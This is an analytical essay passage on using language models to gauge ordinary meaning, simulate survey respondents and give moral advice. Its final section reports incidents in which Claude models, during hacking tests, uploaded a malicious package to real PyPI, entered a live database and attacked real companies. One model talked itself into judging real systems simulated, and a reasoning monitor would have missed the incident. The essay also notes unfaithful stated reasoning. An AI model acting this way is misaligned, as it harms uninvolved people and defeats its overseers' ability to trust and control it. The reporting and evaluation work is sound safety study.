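According to *Speaking of Language* (2026), the judges hope that training on a huge amount of ordinary usage will produce accurate, perhaps even superhuman, conclusions about meaning. Early tests encouraged this hope. *Judge AI* (2026) reports that Engel and McAdams asked GPT about the rule "no vehicles in the park", which lawyers have argued over for decades, and that Arbel and Hoffman found several models could work out what ambiguous contract terms had meant when the parties signed.

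Purushothama and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 138 scenarios based on real insurance policies. About 1,300 American native speakers had already judged the scenarios, with roughly 30 judgements for each. In one, the question is whether a satellite navigation system damaged in a crash is a car "accessory". The researchers put each scenario to 15 models in nine wordings. In some, they only changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", while in others they asked whether the model agreed that the person was not covered.

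Three small models gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. A model's verdict on a scenario stayed the same across all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 cases. That figure makes the models look worse than they are, because one wording asks whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, which would confuse many people. GPT-4 was consistent across all nine wordings for only 5 scenarios, but across at least seven wordings for 125. The human respondents saw only one form of the question, so we don't know how consistent they would have been.

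The comparison with people matters more. The table gives each model's result on the wording that suited it best. The middle column shows the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's probabilities explain. The last column shows how often those probabilities matched the majority verdict, using the best cut-off the researchers chose for each model.

| Model | Variation accounted for | Agreement with the majority |
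|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 52% | 79% |
| Ministral (8 billion) | 27% | 69% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 18% | 64% |
| Always answering "covered" | | 61% |

No model could be expected to score 100%. If the public is evenly split on a scenario, the share of 30 people who say "covered" has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.09,

or nine percentage points, so another 30 people could easily produce the opposite majority.

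Some of GPT-4's errors went far beyond that. In one scenario a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer "covered", which only 17% of people chose, presumably because paint isn't water. The prompt may have contributed to the error, because the researchers had added an instruction to consider only how people would understand "internal source", and a bath is an internal source.

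Purushothama and colleagues also describe a study by Martínez that used real court cases. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez concludes that models can track public understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues got nearly the same figure and conclude that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and doesn't indicate when. The two conclusions are compatible. Even if judges do no better on their own, a model could help them only if it tends to be right where they are wrong and they can tell which cases those are.

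These are old models, and part of the problem has since eased. In a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, GPT-5 was fairly consistent across wordings when it reasoned before answering, but its judgments still matched people's poorly. Newsom measured only consistency with his thirty queries, and a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong about what people mean.

A term may also have no single ordinary meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking for "the" ordinary meaning assumes that one exists. If 55 out of 100 people think an ambulance breaks the rule against vehicles in the park, an accurate reply would report the split, and a judge would then have to decide what to do about it. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about how to judge the accuracy of an interpretation, and cites experiments by Kevin Tobia in which dictionaries,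 collections of text and ordinary people's intuitions gave different results.

### English as the standard

Courts outside the English-speaking world have another reason for caution. Weinberg (2026), in *Linguistic and Conceptual Justice in AI*, reports that the philosophers Çağla Çimendereli, Filippo Contesi and Masaharu Mizumoto drafted the Cagliari Statement and opened it for signature. They object to what they call "cross-linguistic deference", the tendency of developers to treat a model's English judgements as correct and differing judgements in other languages as errors, even though only about 6% of the world's people speak English natively.

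The French word "mouton" can mean the meat as well as the animal, while the English word "sheep" means only the animal. If a French court asked whether a contract for "mouton" included chops, a model that had learned to keep its answers in line with English might wrongly say no.

Developers have a good reason to want some consistency. A model should give the same element as the forty-first in every language, and a parent who asks about vaccines in Italian should get the same facts as one who asks in English. The statement is about the meanings of words, which can differ between languages without anyone being mistaken. It calls for training separately on each language, using rich data on how ordinary speakers use their words.

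In experiments with taarof, models followed the Iranian custom much better in Persian, which suggests that English doesn't override everything. But this doesn't establish that a model's Persian words have the meanings Iranians give them. Testing that would take something like the insurance study, with Iranian respondents.

### Simulated respondents

Social scientists also use models more ambitiously, having a model answer as if it were the person being surveyed rather than asking it what people think. A researcher describes a person in the prompt, asks a survey question, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of imagined respondents. The method, known as silicon sampling, costs very little, whereas one estimate puts the cost of a survey for the US government at $65,000.

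*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) applies the idea of using models as evidence of what people think to law. Judges often have to decide what a reasonable person would think or do. In one famous case, Pepsi ran an advertisement that offered a fighter jet in exchange for points, and a judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken it as a real offer. The advertisement was aimed at teenagers, and the judge had no easy way to find out how they had understood it.

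Asking a model about that case would prove little, because the ruling appears in many textbooks and the model has probably read them. Showing it two versions of a new case side by side could also bias its answers, because models tend to give users what they seem to want, and a model that sees both versions can guess that its answers are supposed to differ. Arbel instead runs thousands of separate sessions, each with no memory of the others, and randomly assigns one version to each, as an experimenter would with people.

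He used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to repeat three published experiments on how laypeople judge legal questions. One concerned negligence. Law students learn the Hand formula, under which someone is negligent if she fails to take a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. If a $100 fence would prevent a 1% chance of $20,000 in damage, P × L is $200, so she should have built the fence. Laypeople give more weight to whether she did what others normally do, and so did the models. In the experiment on consent, models agreed with people that a lie about what kind of transaction someone is entering undermines her consent more than a lie about some other fact, even one that matters more to her. In the experiment on contracts, they judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair, as consumers do.

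These patterns contradict what textbooks teach, so the models weren't just repeating legal doctrine. But the experiments were already in print and could have been in the training data, as descriptions of blickets were for earlier models. New scenarios reduce this risk but don't remove it, since a model could apply a published finding to a new case.

Arbel also found that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. The models exaggerated some effects and understated others. The direction of an effect may be enough for a regulator who wants to know whether a warning label confuses people at all, but a regulator deciding whether a clearer label is worth its cost needs to know the size of the effect.

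Running more sessions can't correct the model's mistakes. The sessions are independent in that none can see the others, but they all come from one model and share its mistakes. Suppose that 60% of the public thinks a fee is unfair, but the model's simulated respondents give that answer 52% of the time. With 10,000 sessions, the standard error is only half a percentage point, so the result looks precise but is eight points off. A survey of 100 real people has a standard error of about five points and would usually come closer.

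Simulated respondents can also be too much alike. If 70% of a group favours a policy, a model that always gives the most likely answer will show every member in favour. Something like this happened with the insurance scenarios, where an older model, InstructGPT, predicted more agreement than people showed, though a few examples in the prompt reduced the error. The same loss of variety appeared in models' estimates of norms across societies and with the clay pot metaphor for death in India. Increasing the randomness of a model's answers would produce more variety, but not necessarily the variety found among people. A simulated poll of older Texans might then show plenty of disagreement, but on different issues and between different people than in a real poll.

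### Reading a clock that runs slow

These errors don't show that a model must understand people to be evidence about them. A clock understands nothing about time, and even one that runs ten minutes slow is useful to anyone who knows it's slow. Understanding isn't enough, either. Newsom understands "landscaping" as well as any native speaker, but he turned to ChatGPT because he was only one speaker and didn't trust his own reaction.

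Knowing the errors is what makes the record usable, and the insurance study shows how far this can go. Purushothama and colleagues fitted a straight line to GPT-4's results, and their published figures imply that

share of people who say "covered" ≈ 0.5 + 0.26 × (D + 0.25)

where D is the probability GPT-4 gives to "covered" minus the probability it gives to "not covered". When GPT-4 puts everything on "covered", D is 1 and the estimate is about 82% of people. When it puts everything on "not covered", D is −1, and about 30% of people would still say "covered". GPT-4 is far more one-sided than the public, but someone with this formula can allow for that.

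The correction works on average, so it is more useful to a researcher with a hundred questions than to a judge with one. For the sculptor's bath, D was 0.85, so the formula predicts that 79% of people would say "covered". The true figure was 17%, and nothing in GPT-4's answer indicated that this scenario was an exception.

The formula may not hold elsewhere, because it describes one model's errors about insurance, measured against Americans who take surveys online. Researchers would need new data from people to apply it to another model, a criminal statute or a group of Georgians who call a cap a toboggan, and the model was supposed to avoid that expense. They can spread the expense over more questions by surveying people on some and using the corrected model for the rest. A court with a single disputed word might do better to follow the Chief Justice's suggestion and ask a hundred people.

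## Whether trusting a model's moral judgement requires that it understand

A survey of a hundred people can settle what "landscaping" ordinarily means, because a word's ordinary meaning is whatever most speakers take it to be. But most people can be wrong about what is right, as most people in many societies once were about slavery. A model that predicted public opinion perfectly could still give bad moral advice, so anyone who relies on its advice needs another reason to trust it.

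People trust a moral adviser on three grounds, and a wise friend usually meets all of them. She has generally been right before (reliability), she sees why the right action is right (grasp of reasons), and she wants things to go well for the people involved (good motives). But a person can have one of these without the others. A con man may understand exactly why it is wrong to rob widows and rob them anyway, and a kind uncle may give terrible advice. Only a grasp of reasons is plainly a kind of understanding, so whether trust requires understanding depends on how far an adviser can be reliable and have good motives without it.

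### Advice that readers rate highly

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in a *New York Times* column called The Ethicist. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 people rate advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o on 50 of these questions. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that the raters found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, nuance was the only quality that showed no clear difference.

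Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, made a similar comparison using GPT-4 and 20 columns published after its release. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style wouldn't decide which answer readers preferred. When readers saw both answers without names, laypeople preferred GPT-4's in 59.6% of choices, business students in 51.3%, and an expert panel of academics and clergy in 55.5%. Only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant, and just 11 of the panel took part in this comparison.

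In a second experiment, 642 laypeople chose between the human expert and the AI under different conditions.

| What people saw | Choices that favoured the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma, but no advice | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 53.7% |

The rise from 27% to 47% suggests that people view a model's advice more favourably once they have read it, but part of the rise may come from the change of question. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. The effect of naming the sources is easier to interpret, because the two groups being compared answered the same question about the same texts.

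On four of the dilemmas, reading the advice made people less likely to choose the AI. One was about whether to move someone's unattended things on a beach. Meincke and colleagues noticed that Appiah told these readers plainly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract.

All these ratings record readers' impressions just after they finished the advice; nobody followed it and reported back. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that a rater who reads quickly might resist an answer to which Appiah had given long thought, and that it is wrongheaded to treat the average rater as more reliable than Appiah. Terwiesch, one of the researchers behind the GPT-4 comparison, said that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good. In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues,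 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4, and gave GPT-4's higher ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, raises the same objection and attributes the result to the way GPT-4 writes.

Average ratings can also hide rare but serious mistakes. Suppose an adviser earns 6 out of 7 on nineteen dilemmas and 1 on the twentieth, where it tells a frightened woman to go back to a violent husband. Its average is 5.75. Most people would rather their daughter consulted a duller adviser that earns 5 every time, even though its average is lower.

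Comparing a model's verdicts with people's measures reliability more directly, but the results depend heavily on the test. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two older models' ratings of 60 situations correlated closely with those of 940 people, yet differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The models rated good actions as better and bad actions as worse than people did, an exaggeration that Eriksson and colleagues also found in ratings of everyday norms. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 identified the more moral of two actions 98.8% of the time in one set of stories. On another well-known collection, GPT-5 and two open models all scored between 50% and 57%. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that tiny changes to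 how a prompt labelled the options could alter older models' choices about which people a self-driving car should spare.

### Expecting more punishment than people do

Someone who asks for moral advice often wants to know how other people will react. Second-order norms, or metanorms, are expectations about who will punish a breach of a norm and how. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang et al., 2026) tested whether models share these expectations. It used 450 everyday breaches, such as wearing a friend's underwear, from a collection of situations that people had described online. For each breach, at least three of 871 American participants judged how the offender would feel and how onlookers would and should respond.

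The respondents expected onlookers' reactions to depend on how well they knew the offender.

| Onlooker | Does nothing | Confronts the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Family and close friends | 22% | 35% |
| Coworkers, acquaintances and distant friends | 38% | 12.5% |
| Strangers | 60% | 8% |

Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, expected more gossip and confrontation from onlookers, and less inaction, than people did. The larger models expected strangers to hold back more than friends. But when asked what onlookers should do rather than what they would do, the models shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The models also mostly overlooked the shame and guilt that an offender's family may feel. These made up about 19% of the emotions people expected in close relatives and friends, but only 4% to 11% of those the models expected.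 A sister who is ashamed of her brother may quietly repay the person he cheated, which a model that expects only anger from her would not predict.

Rai and colleagues suggest that training text contains too much moral outrage, or that post-training rewards decisive condemnation, but they didn't test either explanation. The first is plausible because people rarely write about the times they noticed something wrong and said nothing. The results cover only American norms. The respondents may also have overestimated how much others would punish, as people often do. If so, the models were even further from how people actually behave.

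Ratings of advice would probably not reveal this mistake. Suppose a man asks whether to tell his family he has lost his job, and a chatbot warns him to expect anger. He may find the warning thoughtful and keep quiet, so he never learns that they would have been kind.

### Knowing what is right and understanding why

The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes moral knowledge from moral understanding in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009). In one of her examples, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but begins to wonder whether it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she doesn't understand why, and she couldn't work out whether using leather is also wrong.

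According to Hills, understanding why something is right or wrong means having a set of abilities. To see what they involve, suppose that the envelope from the widow's estranged brother also contains a note explaining that the money is the first repayment of a large sum he borrowed from her husband years ago. Before he died, her husband told her that he had forgiven the loan and asked her to tell her brother. She hasn't, and she could use the money. She asks a chatbot whether it's all right to say nothing.

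Presumably she should tell him, because he no longer owes the money and is paying only because she has kept that from him. Someone who understands this can do everything in the table.

| Ability | In the widow's case |
|---|---|
| Follow another person's explanation | See the point when a friend says that her brother is paying a debt that no longer exists |
| Explain it in one's own words | Tell her daughter why she has to ring him |
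| Reach the conclusion from the reason | Hear about the forgiven loan and conclude that she should speak up |
| Reach the right conclusion in a similar case | Conclude that she may accept the money if her husband had never forgiven the loan |
| Find the reason, given the conclusion | Hear that she should speak up and work out why |
| Find the reason in a similar case | Hear that she may accept the money from a loan her husband never forgave, and work out why |

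Hills's list in effect treats understanding as a set of abilities that must extend to new cases. Someone who had memorised the answer and its explanation could do most of the things in the table but would fail when the facts changed. A current model could probably do all of them, because people have written so much about debts, promises and honesty.

The example is easy for a model, however, because it contains hardly any irrelevant detail. A real message from the widow might run to a thousand words about the funeral, her brother's divorce and the price of the flowers, with the forgiven loan mentioned in the middle. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing tests for using ready-made scenarios that highlight the moral features, for scoring verdicts instead of reasoning, and for seldom checking whether a model notices that it needs more information.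 On scenarios of this kind, the models tested generally reasoned better than people without training in ethics. When the relevant features were mixed in with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than those people.

Tests have begun to assess how models reason about moral questions. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 evaluations and found that most still concentrated on verdicts. For *MoReBench* (2025), by contrast, 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote criteria for marking the reasoning, including what a good answer ought to consider.

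### Moral competence and its imitation

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities ask what would show that a model isn't merely imitating moral reasoning. Their 2026 *Nature* paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguishes moral performance, or producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, or producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. The "facsimile problem" is their name for the difficulty of telling the two apart. They propose combining adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation, with confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence.

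An adversarial version of the widow's case might keep the familiar words but change what they mean. Suppose her husband had said he forgave her brother, but was talking about an old insult, not the loan. A model that connects "forgave" with "no longer owes" will give the wrong answer. A confirmatory test might change one fact at a time and check that the answer depends on whether her husband forgave the loan, not on whether the money came in an envelope or by bank transfer.

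Morality itself raises two further difficulties. A moral decision depends on many considerations, some of them not moral, and their importance varies with the context. People also disagree about morality, and companies sell the same model all over the world. In some families, for example, a brother who is told that his debt no longer exists would feel insulted and insist on paying. A competent model should be able to tell when there are several acceptable answers, and a test with a single correct verdict can't measure that ability.

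Haas and colleagues think this matters in practice because competence is the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives the example of deciding who receives an organ transplant. A hospital can't test a model on every future patient. If the model has been right so far because it weighs need and the chance of success, the hospital has some reason to expect it to be right about the next patient. The hospital has much less reason to expect this if the model has relied on a feature that happened to accompany need in the test cases. So a model could be reliable without understanding, but people would have little reason to expect it to be reliable in cases unlike those they have checked.

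### Reasons given and reasons used

A model that tells the widow to ring her brother can also explain why, but its explanation may have little to do with how it reached the answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes explanations that seem plausible to a reader from explanations that identify what produced a decision, and argues that models should so far be credited only with the plausible kind.

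A model's stated reasons can differ from what led it to its answer. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models several worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on a new question, even when it was wrong, and defended the choice with arguments that never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) cites later work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, also often gave reasoning that didn't reflect how they reached their answers. It warns that a model's talk of universal principles may be a style it picked up in post-training.

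People also give false accounts of their own reasons. In an experiment from the 1970s, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for the quality of its fabric, and hardly anyone thought its position had mattered. If giving a false account of one's reasons ruled out moral understanding, few people would have any.

Whether it matters depends on what the widow does with the explanation. If it draws her attention to the fact that her brother owes nothing, she can judge for herself whether that is a good reason, and the reason is equally good wherever it came from. If she plans to let the model settle the rest of the estate, she needs to know what determines its answers, and its explanation is weak evidence of that. She would learn more by changing the facts and asking again.

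### Taking someone's word for it

Philosophers say that someone relies on moral testimony when she accepts a moral conclusion because another person says so. Hills thinks people usually have good reason to avoid relying on it. A person who only takes a friend's word can do the right thing, but she can't do it for the reasons that make it right, and she can't justify her action to the people it affects. If the widow rings her brother because a chatbot told her to, the chatbot's advice is a poor answer when he asks why she is telling him now.

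There is also a good case for relying on someone else's moral judgement. In "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" (1999), Karen Jones describes Peter, who lives in a shared house and doesn't want sexist housemates but is bad at recognising them. The women in the house are good at it. If he insists on seeing the sexism for himself before he believes them, he will keep voting for sexist applicants. Taking their word is responsible, and he may learn to recognise sexism himself. The widow also has reason to distrust her own judgement, because she would like to keep the money.

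Peter can tell that the women are good judges because he has lived with the people they warned him about. A moral adviser's record is often harder to check. The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that anyone can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but people can check moral judgements only by making some of their own. They therefore choose advisers whose judgement they respect on questions where they feel sure, and they can test a model the same way. However, Terwiesch told Scientific American that a model can argue in the style of Appiah, Mother Teresa or Barack Obama. He meant this as a recommendation, and several perspectives can help someone think. But an adviser that argues equally well for whatever position a user requests gives her no reason to accept its conclusion on trust.

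Hills's argument concerns the person who receives advice, so it applies even if the adviser understands everything. Eleanor's friend may be a brilliant moral philosopher, but Eleanor still doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong. A model that understands nothing could nevertheless help the widow to understand, if it mentions a consideration she had pushed out of her mind. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes scholars who want artificial advisers to work like this, by questioning people's assumptions instead of giving verdicts. A user needs to trust such an adviser far less, because she does the judging, but she still needs to trust it somewhat, because she can't weigh a consideration that it leaves out.

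### Knowing values and caring about them

Good motives matter most when a model acts by itself and nobody checks each step. Collins doubts that models can have a moral compass without an upbringing, but researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have mostly argued instead about whether a system that knows what people value will act on those values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the danger in "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007). A man's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he has a device that brings about whatever outcome he specifies. He asks for her to be far from the building. The device does this by making the gas main explode, which hurls her body away. He had also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things he would never have thought to list.

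In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made part of this problem much easier. GPT-4 can tell that the man would not want his mother blown out of the building, and it can judge many other outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. On Barnett's reading, Yudkowsky, his colleague Nate Soares and others at MIRI had expected it to be very hard to get a usable specification of human values before machines became dangerously capable. Developers now have something close to such a specification, which they can consult and use in training. Barnett did not claim that this solved the whole problem, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to remain ignorant of what people want.

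Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the hard part is getting a system to pursue what people value. A very capable system would learn what those things are, just as it would learn chemistry, because knowing them helps it predict what people will do. A con man who knows what widows care about is better at robbing them. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training a system to behave well needn't give it the matching motive. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who ate food rich in energy, but the motive they evolved was a taste for sweetness, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy.

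The two sides partly have different uses of a model in mind. Barnett imagines it as a judge whose verdicts developers could use to train or check another system. Yudkowsky and Soares's second objection to this use is that a powerful system in training will find whatever the judge wrongly approves of. A judge that is right about ordinary cases may be wrong about the strange ones that such a search turns up. How often current models act on the values they can state is a separate question that experiments can address.

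### A constitution that relies on judgement

Anthropic has based much of Claude's training on the hope that Claude's moral judgement can be trusted. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, a document that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. For almost everything else, it explains Anthropic's reasons and leaves Claude to weigh the considerations in each case.

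The constitution defends this choice partly on the grounds that training a model on a narrow rule might teach it a broader lesson. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone mentions emotional troubles, even when that wouldn't serve the person, the model might learn that it is the sort of entity that protects itself before it helps people. Hills's point about similar cases has a practical use here, because someone who understands why a rule exists can also see when it doesn't apply.

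Anthropic doesn't rely on Claude's moral judgement alone. In its constitution, it asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight, even over its other ethical values, because training might have left those values flawed in ways Claude couldn't detect. *Governing AI through character*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's public texts, points out that this priority also determines which disagreements count as legitimate. Claude may object or refuse a harmful request, but the company treats some other kinds of resistance as misalignment. Anthropic also makes many of the moral judgements itself when it chooses the principles and training examples.

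A model that acts for people also needs to know what they expect of a model, which may differ from what they expect of one another. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked British adults to rate ways of dividing £10 between two people. Participants judged offers less appropriate when an LLM made them on someone's behalf than when the person did, although the most common ratings stayed the same. In a related game, people also found it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a person's. Claude could therefore misjudge what people would accept from it, even if it knew what they would accept from another person.

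### What Mythos 5 did on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking skill. The models had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is standard in such tests.

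The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. It planned to publish a malicious program on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and wait for the fictional company to download it. When it ran into PyPI's bot protection, it wrote in its reasoning that this smelled like the real internet. In the next step it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people's software and "not okay". It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated and went ahead. Fifteen outside systems, all probably security companies' scanners, installed the program. One leaked a password, which Mythos 5 used to enter the live database of the company that ran the system.

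So Mythos 5 could state the norm and apply it to what it was about to do, but it misjudged the facts. Anthropic showed other copies of the same model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps. Similarly, a widow who wants to keep her brother's money can persuade herself that her husband wasn't serious about forgiving the loan, without denying that keeping the money would be wrong if he was.

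Anthropic then replayed the incident from the moment of decision with altered evidence to see whether the model would act differently. With signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the next step towards the attack stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the program by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

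In these results, Mythos 5 seems to have followed the norm only when the evidence left no room for doubt. If it had cared nothing about harming real people, the plain statement should have made no difference, but strong evidence should have been enough for a model that consistently followed the norm. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that knowing the norm did little to prevent the harm, while Barnett can point out that Anthropic found no sign of a goal other than the assigned task, and no attempt to hide anything.

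The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and attacked it. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised it was on the real internet, but in most replays it carried on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers separate tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in ways that affected real people and organisations.

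Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. But in a business test, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical. This case is milder, but it suggests that the underlying habit isn't confined to hacking.

The assessment also shows why a model's stated reasons are a poor basis for trust. Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it now says it inferred too much from what the models wrote. One of its newer monitoring systems, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's reasoning.

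Further training seems to help. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would have done on the real internet. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. That is some evidence that developers can strengthen the connection between what a model knows and what it does. But Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed that Mythos 5 would behave this badly.

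In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that it was permitted to act only on the systems named in its task. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. It did so in 55% after one further step of its own work, and in 40% after three. An explicit rule therefore lost its effect almost as quickly as the model's own judgement had.

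When the widow asks for advice, the model has just read the facts and hasn't yet done anything it would need to justify. An agent that has spent two days settling her husband's estate, and has already entered her brother's repayments as income, may be in a position more like Mythos 5's. If she lets it handle the money, she would do well to repeat her instructions just before each transfer and check the transfer herself, since Mythos 5 carried on in one replay out of ten even with a fresh reminder.
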